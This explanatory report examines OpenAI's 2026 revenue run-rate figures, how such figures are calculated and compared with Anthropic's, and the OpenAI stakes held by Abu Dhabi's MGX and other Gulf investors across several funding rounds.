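# Middle Eastern investors' stakes in OpenAI and what its $40 billion revenue rate means for them

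## What did Bloomberg report, and who are the investors concerned?

OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, has several shareholders from the Middle East. The best known is MGX, an AI investment company backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, one of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). OpenAI is still private, so its shares have no daily market price, and most holders from the region have not published how many they own. In August 2026, the financial news service Bloomberg published two reports, about four days apart, that are relevant to what those shares might be worth.

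### The revenue report of 13 August

On 13 August Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $40 billion, roughly double the rate at the end of 2025. Annualised revenue, or the revenue run rate, is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. The figure came from people familiar with the company's performance who spoke anonymously, and OpenAI declined to comment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), a summary on a payments-industry news site. The end-of-2025 figure is firmer because it came from OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, who put the rate above $20 billion, according to 鲍's *冲刺IPO，OpenAI年化收入已达400亿美元*, a report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

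Accounts of the report differ on whether OpenAI's revenue rate has already passed $40 billion. The Chinese accounts say it has, while Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) says it is about to. The figure is a run rate, which describes the company's current pace, and the revenue OpenAI books for the year can be quite different. A reader could easily take Semafor's headline to mean that OpenAI will earn $40 billion in 2026, which the report did not claim.

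Bloomberg's sources credited the acceleration partly to AI coding software, with help from subscriptions and a young advertising business. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, told staff in an internal message about a new hire that the run rate had risen more than 20 percent in July alone. The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI Projects $40 Billion in Annualized Revenue as IPO Nears, Accelerating Growth* adds that revenue from business customers rose 32 percent that month. OpenAI had meanwhile cut some prices, and Semafor noted that cost-conscious customers were turning to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

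OpenAI also no longer had the highest revenue run rate among companies of its kind. Its rival Anthropic had announced a run rate above $47 billion in May, though Bloomberg cautioned that the two companies may calculate the figure differently. On 17 August, the same day as the Middle East item, Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cited a newer Bloomberg figure of more than $65 billion for Anthropic.

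### The Middle East item of 17 August

Bloomberg's second report discussed what the revenue figure means for the Gulf. The wording below is translated from the Russian business news agency Prime's summary, *OpenAI приносит $40 млрд* (ПРАЙМ, 2026), not from Bloomberg's own text, so some of the emphasis may be the agency's. The date is at least about right, because the summary also mentions a takeover bid for Abu Dhabi's port operator, which *L'imad announces intention to acquire 100% shares of AD Ports Group* (Khan, 2026) reported on 17 August as well.

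According to the item, the $40 billion rate is one more sign of how profitable AI may turn out to be for Middle Eastern investors who have put billions into it. The passage that the agency quotes from Bloomberg says OpenAI's results "serve as an important indicator for regional funds" that are making long-term bets on AI. It adds that the boom has also raised spending on infrastructure in the Gulf countries themselves. Governments there are paying for data centres and power supply, and the work has run into trouble because of the war with Iran, which began in February 2026. The funds therefore need to follow both the returns of AI companies and the cost of building at home. Unnamed analysts advise them to expect more volatility in technology markets.

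ПРАЙМ gives little basis for estimating what any fund stands to gain. It names no fund as an OpenAI shareholder and gives no stake sizes, purchase prices or valuation of the company. The only fund it names, Abu Dhabi's L'imad Holding, appears only as a buyer of other companies. L'imad is bidding for the port operator at a valuation of $8.66 billion and plans to take TAQA, a company worth $81 billion, private. The rest of the item covers a world oil shortage and two oil spills, so the OpenAI passage seems to be one entry in a regional news round-up rather than the result of research into holdings. The agency's headline translates as "the Middle East counts its profit from AI", but the text doesn't describe a profit that anyone has made.

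"Indicator" is also a loose word here. A fund that owns OpenAI shares may read the revenue figure as news about the worth of those shares, while a fund that owns none may still read it as news about the market for AI in general. *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target* (Rao, 2026) gave the second reason for the interest in OpenAI's numbers that October, explaining that people see them as key to judging underlying demand for the most advanced models. The Circuit's *Sam Altman approaches Gulf funds for OpenAI expansion*, for example, lists the Qatar Investment Authority, Qatar's state fund, as a backer of Anthropic. Good news about demand for AI would be good news for that fund too, unless OpenAI's growth came at Anthropic's expense. So "regional funds" with "long-term bets on AI" need not be OpenAI shareholders, and the item is not evidence of which funds own OpenAI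 shares.

### OpenAI as an investment

OpenAI offers investors very fast growth, but with heavy losses and a payoff some years away. Leaked audited accounts show that revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, with substantial losses as spending on research and computing outran sales, according to RTTNews' *OpenAI Revenue Surges To $13 Bln, But Losses Continue To Mount*. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue reached $10 billion, about 50 percent more than in the second, but the company still made large operating losses, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Sky News Arabia's *شركة OpenAI تواصل تكبد خسائر كبيرة رغم ارتفاع إيراداتها*. In February, Ghaffary (2026) reported in *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* that the company projected revenue of more than $280 billion for that year. That is about seven times the August run rate (calculated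 here).

Shareholders in a company with losses on this scale can expect to make money mainly by selling their shares for more than they paid. The obvious time to sell would be an initial public offering (IPO), when a company first lists its shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI had filed confidential papers for one by August, but in early October Bloomberg reported from unnamed sources that the company had put the listing off until at least 2027, according to RYT9's *OpenAI เจรจากองทุน UAE* (2026), a Thai account. Meanwhile, the revenue figures kept rising. According to Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026), the Financial Times reported a run rate nearing $50 billion in September, and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected $70 billion by the end of the year.

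### Sovereign wealth funds and MGX

The "regional funds" in the Bloomberg item are mostly sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned investment funds. Such funds can be very large. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund managed $1.15 trillion in 2024, up from about $925 billion a year earlier, according to figures from the research firm Global SWF in Arab News' *Saudi PIF rises to 4th among sovereign wealth funds*.

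Oil and gas states have a particular reason to keep such funds, because their public income depends heavily on commodities whose prices they do not fully control and for which demand may one day shrink. A fund turns part of that income into assets that should earn money whatever happens to oil. NBC New York's *Middle Eastern funds are plowing billions of dollars into hottest AI startups*, published at the time of OpenAI's 2024 funding round, described technology investments as a hedge for Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Kuwait and Qatar. It cited data from PitchBook, a firm that tracks private investments, showing that AI investing by the region's government-backed funds had grown fivefold in a year. Soliman (2026) gives a similar motive for the Gulf's bet on AI in a primer for the Middle East Institute in Washington, arguing that oil and gas will stay in the energy mix for the foreseeable future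 but that the Gulf states cannot count on the same revenue and influence from them.

These funds face financial constraints despite their size. The Saudi fund's net profit fell in 2024 as operating costs and interest rose and it wrote down the value of delayed projects. Arab News reports that the fund has since shifted towards holding cash and assets that produce revenue, and that AI infrastructure is among the areas due to receive more money. Gulf sovereign wealth funds kept buying during the war, at least at first. Fortune (2026) reported in June that they had stepped up their dealmaking over the previous few months.

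AI companies look to the Gulf because few investors can write cheques as large as a leading developer needs. *AI's Road to Success May Be Built on Oil Wealth* (Nair, 2025), published in Bloomberg's weekly newsletter on Middle Eastern money, calls the industry "notoriously capital intensive". Early in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the region to meet top investors, including Abu Dhabi's funds, while the company was seeking as much as $50 billion.

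MGX is the investor at the centre of the story. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi conceived it in 2023, shortly after ChatGPT had started a worldwide scramble for AI, because the emirate decided it needed an investment vehicle for this technology alone. The emirate's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council established the company in March 2024. Its founding partners were Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that is also OpenAI's partner in a large data-centre project there.

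Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs MGX. Middle East AI News' *MGX closes near-$50 billion raise for AI bets* notes that he also chairs the council that created it. Mubadala supplied the rest of the original leadership. Its chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, became MGX's vice-chairman, and Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi moved from Mubadala to become MGX's first chief executive. These roles tie the company closely to the state. The ownership split is less clear, since the article names the founding partners but doesn't give either one's percentage stake.

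MGX invests outside investors' money as well as Abu Dhabi's. By mid-2026 it had raised close to $50 billion for MGX Fund I, a figure Bloomberg also attributed to unnamed people. The money came from regional sovereign wealth funds, pension funds around the world and other large institutions, so any gain on the fund's investments would belong partly to them. MGX aims to manage $100 billion in assets, less than a tenth of what the Saudi fund held in 2024 (calculated here).

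MGX invests in data centres and other AI infrastructure, computer chips, and AI technology such as models and software. OpenAI's revenue matters to MGX both because MGX has bought OpenAI shares several times and because it invests in the kind of infrastructure that OpenAI and its competitors need. MGX has also backed some of those competitors, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI.

### How a private company's shares get a price

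A private company raises money mostly through funding rounds, in which it creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. That price implies a value for the whole company, which people quote in two ways.

A hypothetical company has 90 shares. Its owners and a fund agree that it is worth $90 million before the fund invests, or $1 million a share. This is the pre-money valuation. The fund then pays the company $10 million for 10 new shares. The company now has 100 shares and an extra $10 million in cash, so its post-money valuation is $100 million, and the fund owns 10 percent. A founder with 45 shares now owns 45 percent of the company, down from 50 percent. This drop is called dilution, but the founder's shares are still worth $45 million.

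Suppose that a year later an employee sells 2 existing shares to a new investor for $2 million each. This is a secondary sale, so the employee receives $4 million and the company receives nothing. At the new price, all 100 shares are worth $200 million, and the fund's 10 shares are worth $20 million. The fund can report a paper gain of $10 million because someone else traded 2 percent of the company, but it might not be able to sell its own 10 shares at that price.

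In October 2025, MGX, SoftBank, Thrive Capital and other investors bought $6.6 billion of OpenAI shares from current and former employees at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, as The Circuit's *OpenAI surges to $500 billion valuation in share sale* reported. Those shares were about 1.3 percent of the company (calculated here). OpenAI had allowed staff to sell more than $10 billion worth, and Bloomberg suggested that the shortfall might reflect employees' confidence in the business.

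In the next large sale of employee shares, which became public in August 2026, OpenAI itself was the buyer. It spent $7 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to unnamed people cited in 金融界's *传OpenAI年化营收突破400亿美元！潜在IPO前夕再获强劲增长动能* (2026). That matched the valuation in the company's latest funding round, which raised a record $122 billion in March. No outside investor had to agree to the August price, so it is weaker evidence than the October 2025 sale of what the shares would fetch on the open market.

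In November 2026, OpenAI began to close a funding round, taking in a first $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The total could reach $20 billion, according to unnamed people cited in الاقتصادية's *أوبن إيه آي" تجمع 11 مليار دولار بتقييم 1.25 تريليون دولار*, a Saudi newspaper report. A Reuters story in Al Bayan's *تمويل بـ11 مليار دولار يرفع قيمة أوبن إيه آي* (2026) gave the same first instalment and valuation, citing a single source. A month earlier, the figures under discussion were at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, with UAE funds including MGX discussing up to $10 billion of it as lead investors. Reports often don't specify whether a valuation is pre-money or post-money, but the difference matters far less for this round than for the one in March, where it was $122 billion.

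## What does a $40 billion revenue rate measure, and what does it leave out?

The $40 billion figure is a run rate. OpenAI had not taken in that much over any twelve months when Bloomberg published its August report. The figure includes only sales, without subtracting their costs.

### Three ways to count revenue

A run rate is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Annual recurring revenue (ARR) is narrower in principle. It counts the yearly value of subscriptions and other continuing sales at their current level, and excludes one-time purchases. Recognised revenue is what accounting rules let a company book for a completed period.

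Suppose a business pays an AI company $1,200 in January for a year's subscription. It also spends $500 that month on extra usage that it will never buy again. The AI company recognises $600 for January, which is one-twelfth of the subscription plus all of the extra usage. Its run rate from this customer is therefore $7,200, while its ARR is $1,200. By the end of December it will have recognised $1,700.

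In practice, people use the first two terms almost interchangeably. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a September report for Axios, used "annual recurring revenue" in its headline and "annualized revenue run rate" in its text for the same OpenAI figure. Companies also have a lot of freedom in how they calculate the figure. Some annualize a quarter's revenue instead of a month's, and others add up the value of contracts for the coming year, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. The summary quotes Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, who compared the attention paid to ARR with studying a kindergarten child's report card.

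The choice of method can change the estimate by billions of dollars. *An Eye on OpenAI*, a PitchBook research note (Rolfes, 2026), puts OpenAI's ARR at between $25 billion and $33 billion at the start of June. It also reports recognised revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter, or $22.8 billion annualised.

### From $2 billion a month to more than $3 billion

A rate of $40 billion a year means revenue of about $3.3 billion a month. OpenAI was taking in nearly $2 billion a month at the end of 2025, according to Financial Times figures in Al-Montasaf's *OpenAI تتكبد خسائر بمليارات الدولارات سنوياً رغم نمو الإيرادات* (2026), a Yemeni news report. That fits the finance chief's statement that the annual rate was then above $20 billion. Revenue averaged about $1.9 billion a month in the first quarter of 2026 (calculated here), so most of the rise came after that quarter.

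July seems to have been the turning point. Brockman told staff that growth that month was more than 20 percent. If growth of exactly 20 percent brought the rate to $40 billion in July, the rate would have been about $33 billion in June, and monthly revenue would have risen from $2.8 billion to $3.3 billion. An extra half a billion dollars or so in one month would have added almost $7 billion to the annualised figure. A single strong month moves the rate this much because the calculation multiplies one month's revenue by 12, so every additional $100 million adds $1.2 billion, whether or not the customers come back.

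Later figures suggest that the June rate was lower. *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026), published on the technology site SiliconANGLE, reported that in October OpenAI told prospective investors its run rate had grown 77 percent in the third quarter, to about $50 billion. That growth implies a rate of about $28 billion at the end of June. OpenAI's second-quarter revenue also suggests a lower rate, since the $6.7 billion it booked averages just under $27 billion a year.

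Growth of 20 percent from $28 billion gives about $34 billion for July, well short of $40 billion. The simplest explanation is that Bloomberg's sources were describing August. Revenue rates of $34 billion in July, $40 billion in August and $50 billion in September would have produced about $10.3 billion for the quarter (calculated here), close to the $10 billion the Wall Street Journal later reported. If OpenAI had already reached $40 billion in July, revenue for the quarter should have been above $11 billion. The $40 billion figure looks sound, but it probably describes a few weeks in August.

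The $40 billion rate is not a forecast of OpenAI's revenue for 2026. According to 董, OpenAI expected in October to book about $35 billion for the year, half the $70 billion annualised rate it forecast for December. Such a gap is normal for a fast-growing company because the year's total includes the smaller early months. Anthropic recognised about $4.6 billion in revenue for 2025, although it had announced a run rate above $9 billion.

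### Where the growth came from

Bloomberg's sources named coding software, subscriptions and advertising, but the evidence for their contributions is uneven. PYMNTS noted that demand rose sharply for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and for ChatGPT Work, which carries out office tasks. Both are AI agents, software that works through multi-step tasks with little supervision. OpenAI released a new generation of models in July. According to *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026), the company told investors privately that growth had picked up since then but gave no numbers.

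OpenAI's revenue run rate from business customers grew 107 percent in the third quarter, compared with 77 percent for the company as a whole. Mills reported that OpenAI added more consumer revenue in that quarter than in all of 2025.

Some of the business growth came at lower prices. In late July, OpenAI cut the price of one version of its GPT-5.6 model by 20 percent and another by 80 percent, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI营收增速放缓亏损扩大，万亿估值面临压力测试* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site. After an 80 percent cut, OpenAI has to sell five times as much usage to earn the same revenue. It also has to supply the computing for that usage, so this kind of revenue growth can cost more than the growth rate suggests.

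Consumer subscriptions still brought in about 60 percent of revenue in early 2026. The most popular plan has cost $20 a month since February 2023, and Huxiu argues that growth in subscription revenue depends mainly on finding more subscribers. According to Rolfes, OpenAI had 55 million paying subscribers at the end of March, and 41 percent leave within a year. Business customers were more loyal, with 88 percent staying at least a year. A large part of OpenAI's revenue is therefore less dependable than the word "recurring" suggests, because the company has to replace many of its subscribers each year to keep sales level.

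Advertising revenue was tiny by comparison, at least in the spring. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February and passed $100 million in annualised advertising revenue within about six weeks, which was less than 0.5% of OpenAI's revenue at the time (calculated here). OpenAI projected $2.5 billion from advertising for all of 2026, which would be a noticeable but still small share of its revenue.

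### What the sales cost

OpenAI spends far more than it earns. Rolfes gives an adjusted operating margin of -122 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, so for every dollar of revenue OpenAI spent $2.22 and lost $1.22. The loss was nearly $7 billion on revenue of $5.7 billion.

"Adjusted" here means the figure leaves out pay in shares. With that pay included, the operating loss was $9.3 billion in the first quarter and $12.3 billion in the second, according to Wall Street Journal figures in CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026). Share pay costs the company no cash, but it dilutes the other shareholders.

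OpenAI's operating loss also grew relative to its revenue, from $1.63 per dollar of revenue in the first quarter to $1.84 in the second (calculated here). Revenue rose by $1 billion between the two quarters while the operating loss rose by $3 billion, so costs rose by about $4 billion.

Audited accounts that leaked in June, obtained by the independent journalist Ed Zitron, show that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.81 billion in 2024. This spending on developing new models exceeded the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI took in from all its customers. Al-Montasaf reports that $10.59 billion of the research and development spending went to Microsoft. According to Huxiu, the second-quarter loss in 2026 equalled almost 60 percent of the loss for all of 2025, which implies a 2025 loss of a little over $20 billion. On that basis, OpenAI lost about as much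 in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, by this report's calculation.

A company can cut research spending, but it can't serve customers without computing power. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, therefore matters more in the long run. Rolfes puts it at 33 percent. In this analysis, OpenAI would need a gross margin of 54 percent to break even on yearly revenue of $30 billion, or 42 percent on $100 billion. At 37 percent, extra revenue would not change its cash flow, and below that level, growth would make it lose cash faster.

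If that is right, doubling the run rate could worsen OpenAI's finances. But the conclusion depends on a few percentage points of gross margin, which outsiders can't check. Huxiu gives a gross margin of 39 percent for the same quarter, down from 42 percent in 2025. At 39 percent, just above PitchBook's threshold, growth would help a little. The PitchBook note also came out before the summer's new models and price cuts, which would both have changed the margin.

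Estimates of cash use differ much more widely. *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that OpenAI used $8.5 billion of cash in 2025 and that internal projections total about $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Rolfes expects cash use of $25 billion in 2026, $57 billion in 2027 and a total of $665 billion through 2030. OpenAI used much less cash in 2025 than it lost, partly because paying employees in shares uses no cash and some bills fall due later.

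That last total is probably a mistake. Huxiu gives the same $665 billion as the amount OpenAI has committed to spend on computing by 2030. This makes more sense, because customers' payments would cover part of the bill. PitchBook's figures for 2026 and 2027 add up to $82 billion, which would leave almost $600 billion for the following three years, even though the note forecasts positive cash flow in 2030.

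Even the lower projection of $278 billion is more than twice the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March. Unless its finances improve faster than it projects, OpenAI will have to raise much more money. Doing so by issuing shares would dilute existing holders who don't buy more.

### Why Anthropic's $47 billion may not be comparable

Anthropic's run rate of $47 billion in May was higher than the one Bloomberg reported for OpenAI in August, but the two companies book some of their sales differently. Both sell some of their AI through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out computing power and software over the internet.

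Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI service through one of these providers. Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, which gives gross revenue. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, which gives net revenue. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, explained this example in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026). Both methods comply with American accounting rules, and the choice depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

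The difference is too small to explain Anthropic's lead in the spring. Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16 percent of the revenue it earns through them, and those sales made up half of its revenue in 2025, according to a Reuters analysis in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*. If the proportions stayed the same in 2026, subtracting those payments would lower Anthropic's rate from $47 billion to about $43 billion (calculated here), still above OpenAI's rate of about $28 billion at the end of June.

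Adjusting OpenAI's figure in the other direction makes a much larger difference and caused considerable confusion in the autumn. On 29 September, Mills reported that OpenAI's run rate was almost $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times reported that the company had told investors it was almost $50 billion. The higher figure, which Wheatley gives as $68 billion, included partners' gross sales because investors had wanted a direct comparison with Anthropic. The lower figure followed OpenAI's own method. Technology shares still fell on the news, and the Nasdaq index lost 1.25 percent that day.

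The correction did not mean that OpenAI had lost $20 billion of sales, and its growth over the quarter was similar by either method, at somewhat more than 70 percent. But mixing the two methods is misleading. Comparing Bloomberg's $40 billion for August with Axios's $70 billion for September would suggest that revenue grew by 75 percent in about six weeks, while on OpenAI's own method it grew by about 25 percent.

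By the gross method, OpenAI's September rate was slightly above the $65 billion that Anthropic reported for July. Anthropic was also growing fast, and sources told Reuters that it would reach $100 billion by the end of the year, so OpenAI had not necessarily overtaken it. According to 董, investors who tried to convert the two companies' figures to a common basis concluded that they didn't have enough information. Damodaran considers either method acceptable in principle if a company applies it consistently.

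Recognised revenue is a somewhat better basis for comparison because it counts sales that have already taken place, although the gross and net problem remains. Anthropic booked about $11.6 billion in the second quarter, against OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Anthropic also reported a small operating profit, but this may not be comparable with OpenAI's reported loss of $12.3 billion. OpenAI's figure includes share-based pay, which Anthropic has left out when presenting such figures to investors in the past.

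### A flat autumn

OpenAI's annualised revenue then barely changed for two months and was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) adds that results for the quarter were running nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal projections.

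| Period | Annualised revenue | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Above $20 billion | Announced by OpenAI's finance chief |
| First quarter of 2026 | About $23 billion | Calculated from reported quarterly revenue |
| End of June 2026 | About $28 billion | Calculated from growth reported in October |
| Mid-August 2026 | Above $40 billion | Reported from unnamed sources |
| September 2026 | Almost $50 billion | Reported from unnamed sources |
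| September 2026, including partners' gross sales | $68 billion to $70 billion | Reported from unnamed sources |
| End of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Reported from unnamed sources |

A billing error may have lowered the November figure a little. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6.2 models on 17 November, it accidentally discounted usage for most customers, so subscribers could do more before they had to buy extra credits. Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI announced on 25 November that the company had fixed the problem. The error lasted about a week and can't explain two months without growth, but because a run rate is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, even a brief loss of sales has a larger effect on it.

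To reach the $70 billion rate it had forecast for the end of the year, OpenAI would need December revenue about 40 percent higher than November's. Missing that target would affect recognised revenue for 2026 much less than it affects the annual rate. OpenAI booked $22.4 billion in the first nine months, and a final quarter at a steady $50 billion rate would add $12.5 billion, bringing the year's total to about $35 billion (calculated here). That is roughly what the company expected in October. The stall matters more for 2027, which OpenAI would begin with monthly revenue of about $4.2 billion instead of the $5.8 billion its forecast implied.

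## Which Middle Eastern investors hold OpenAI shares, and how did they get them?

MGX is the only Middle Eastern investor that OpenAI named when it announced its record funding round in March 2026. By then MGX had been buying OpenAI shares for almost a year and a half. The announcements and press reports of these deals don't give the amount MGX paid. Some other funds in the region have an indirect interest in OpenAI through their investments in a fund that MGX manages.

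### The first purchase, October 2024

OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a post-money valuation of $157 billion. Abu Dhabi's MGX, then seven months old, took part in the round. Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX participates in OpenAI’s record $6.6 billion fundraise* called MGX a significant investor, but EnterpriseAM, a business news service, noted that nobody had disclosed exactly how much it invested.

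The known investments by others put a loose upper limit on MGX's. Thrive Capital, the American venture capital firm that led the round, committed $1.25 billion, and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, reportedly put in about $500 million. That leaves about $4.9 billion for MGX and at least six others, including Microsoft and Nvidia (calculated here). Lead investors usually make one of the largest investments in a round, so MGX probably paid much less than $4.9 billion.

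Some of the money reportedly came through special purpose vehicles, which are companies set up to make a single investment. Several backers put money into the vehicle, and it buys the shares in its own name. OpenAI's cap table, the list of its shareholders and their stakes, would then show the vehicle but not its backers, so other Middle Eastern investors could have joined the 2024 round without their names becoming public.

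### The $300 billion round, 2025

MGX invested in OpenAI again in a 2025 round that valued the company at $300 billion. The evidence is a statement about an MGX board meeting from the Abu Dhabi Media Office, part of the emirate's government. It listed "an additional major investment in OpenAI" among the deals the directors had endorsed. Khan reported the statement on 28 September 2025 in *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals*.

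The purchase may have happened in the summer. After the board's previous meeting, in May, Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2025* (2025) mentioned OpenAI only as one of MGX's existing investments. But boards often review deals after they happen, so the two statements don't establish when the purchase took place.

"Major" is also hard to interpret. SoftBank led the round, but OpenAI raised the money in parts, and the American firm Dragoneer led the part that closed around August, investing $2.8 billion. According to Fortune (2025), investors wanted about five times as many shares as were on offer, and OpenAI gave many early backers less than they had asked for so that it could bring in new investors. Fortune named twelve investors in that part, but not MGX. MGX may have bought in another part, or Fortune's list may be incomplete.

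### The employee share sale, October 2025

The evidence that MGX took part in the $6.6 billion sale of employee shares is weaker, because it comes from unnamed sources. *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) cited a person familiar with the sale who named MGX as a buyer, alongside Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer and T. Rowe Price, an American asset manager. A Reuters story published by RTÉ, *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*, named the same five buyers, also citing a single source.

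MGX very likely took part in the sale, because two news agencies agree on the buyers and MGX commented in response to questions about it. The comment did not confirm the purchase, however. MGX's spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm was "a significant investor across multiple funding rounds", but this was a secondary sale, not a funding round.

Entarabi's *UAE’s MGX Invests $6.6 Billion in OpenAI* credits MGX with buying all the shares, which is impossible if the other four firms bought some. It would also have been a huge commitment for MGX, which aims to invest about $10 billion a year, according to Semafor. OpenAI also happened to raise $6.6 billion in its October 2024 round, so the two deals are easy to confuse.

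### What "co-led" means in March 2026

OpenAI closed its next round on 31 March 2026, with $122 billion of commitments and a post-money valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI (2026) named six co-leads: SoftBank, MGX, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, the private equity firm TPG, and accounts advised by T. Rowe Price. Two months later, the UAE's state news agency reported that MGX's board had reviewed its "participation as co-lead" in the round (Sharjah 24, *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026*, 2026). Being a co-lead does not necessarily mean that MGX supplied a large part of the money.

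It can't have, because three technology companies supplied most of it.

| Source of the money | Amount | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion, of which $35 billion is conditional | Reported by Bloomberg |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | Reported by Bloomberg |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | Reported by Bloomberg |
| Individual investors, through banks | Over $3 billion | Announced by OpenAI |
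| MGX, Microsoft and all other institutions | Roughly $9 billion | Calculated here |

OpenAI has not disclosed MGX's share of the $9 billion in the last row. It named 25 investors who must have shared that amount: Microsoft, the five co-leads other than SoftBank, and 19 other institutions. An equal split would give each about $360 million (calculated here). MGX probably bought more than that, since co-leads normally invest more than the average, but its purchase must have been less than $9 billion because the other investors also bought shares.

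MGX co-led the last and smallest institutional part of the round. SoftBank, Nvidia and Amazon had made their commitments in February, when RTÉ reported that OpenAI expected more investors to join. On 24 March, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Set to Raise $10 Billion From MGX, Coatue, Thrive* (2026) reported that the company was about to raise roughly $10 billion more from venture investors. MGX, Andreessen Horowitz, D. E. Shaw Ventures, TPG and T. Rowe Price were to co-lead this financing. OpenAI's final announcement listed these five firms as co-leads alongside SoftBank, which had invested far more than any of them, at $30 billion.

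Investors normally propose terms, and the lead investor negotiates the valuation with the company, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026). MGX may not have had much influence over the price in March, since three much larger investors had already committed. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Meets Mideast Investors for $50 Billion Round* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still seeking a valuation of about $750 billion to $830 billion when Altman met Abu Dhabi's funds in January. MGX could have influenced the terms then, but the public accounts don't show whether it did.

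The $122 billion also includes $35 billion of Amazon's share that Amazon will owe only if OpenAI goes public or reaches a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Without that money, the round comes to $87 billion (calculated here).

### Two purchases are missing from the public record

MGX seems to have bought OpenAI shares in more than these four deals. In a May 2026 board statement, it described the March round as its "fifth follow-on" in OpenAI. A follow-on is a further investment in a company the investor already partly owns, so this implies six purchases, including the first. If MGX first bought in October 2024, two of those purchases are unidentified.

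The two MGX follow-on investments missing from the public record must date from before the March round. In late February, a statement in Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026* (2026) already mentioned a fourth follow-on, although the public record then contained only two, the $300 billion round and the employee share sale.

The simplest explanation is that MGX counts separate payments as separate investments. The $300 billion round came in parts, and MGX may have bought in more than one of them. In that case, the four known deals cover everything MGX has bought. But MGX may also have bought shares from existing holders in unreported deals, and then any estimate based only on the four known deals will be too low.

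MGX doesn't appear to have added to this total by late November, although it and other UAE funds were discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in October. Varghese's 23 November overview of MGX's holdings, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, also lists the March round as the fifth follow-on and mentions no later purchase.

### Who gains or loses through MGX?

MGX's owners and the outside investors in its funds share the gains and losses on its OpenAI shares. The owners appear to be its founding partners, Mubadala and G42, and executives from both sit on its board. The state bears Mubadala's share of any gain or loss. G42 has at least one private shareholder. In 2024, EnterpriseAM reported from unnamed sources that Ray Dalio, an American hedge fund manager, held a stake in G42, which would give him a very small indirect interest in OpenAI.

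Mubadala and G42 may each own half of MGX, but the evidence is poor. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited*, a page on a highly partisan website, summarises a form that MGX's management company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in July 2025. According to the page, subsidiaries of Mubadala and G42 each hold between 50 and 75 percent of MGX's parent company, which is possible only if each holds exactly half. But the page also gives a higher figure for Mubadala, so the equal split needs checking against the form itself.

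The outside money is in MGX Fund I. MGX announced on 1 July 2026 that the fund had raised $49 billion, above its original target of $45 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026). Investors have promised to provide this money when the fund needs it, so the fund may have invested much less so far. It had backed 14 companies by then, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists OpenAI among them, along with SpaceX, TikTok and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

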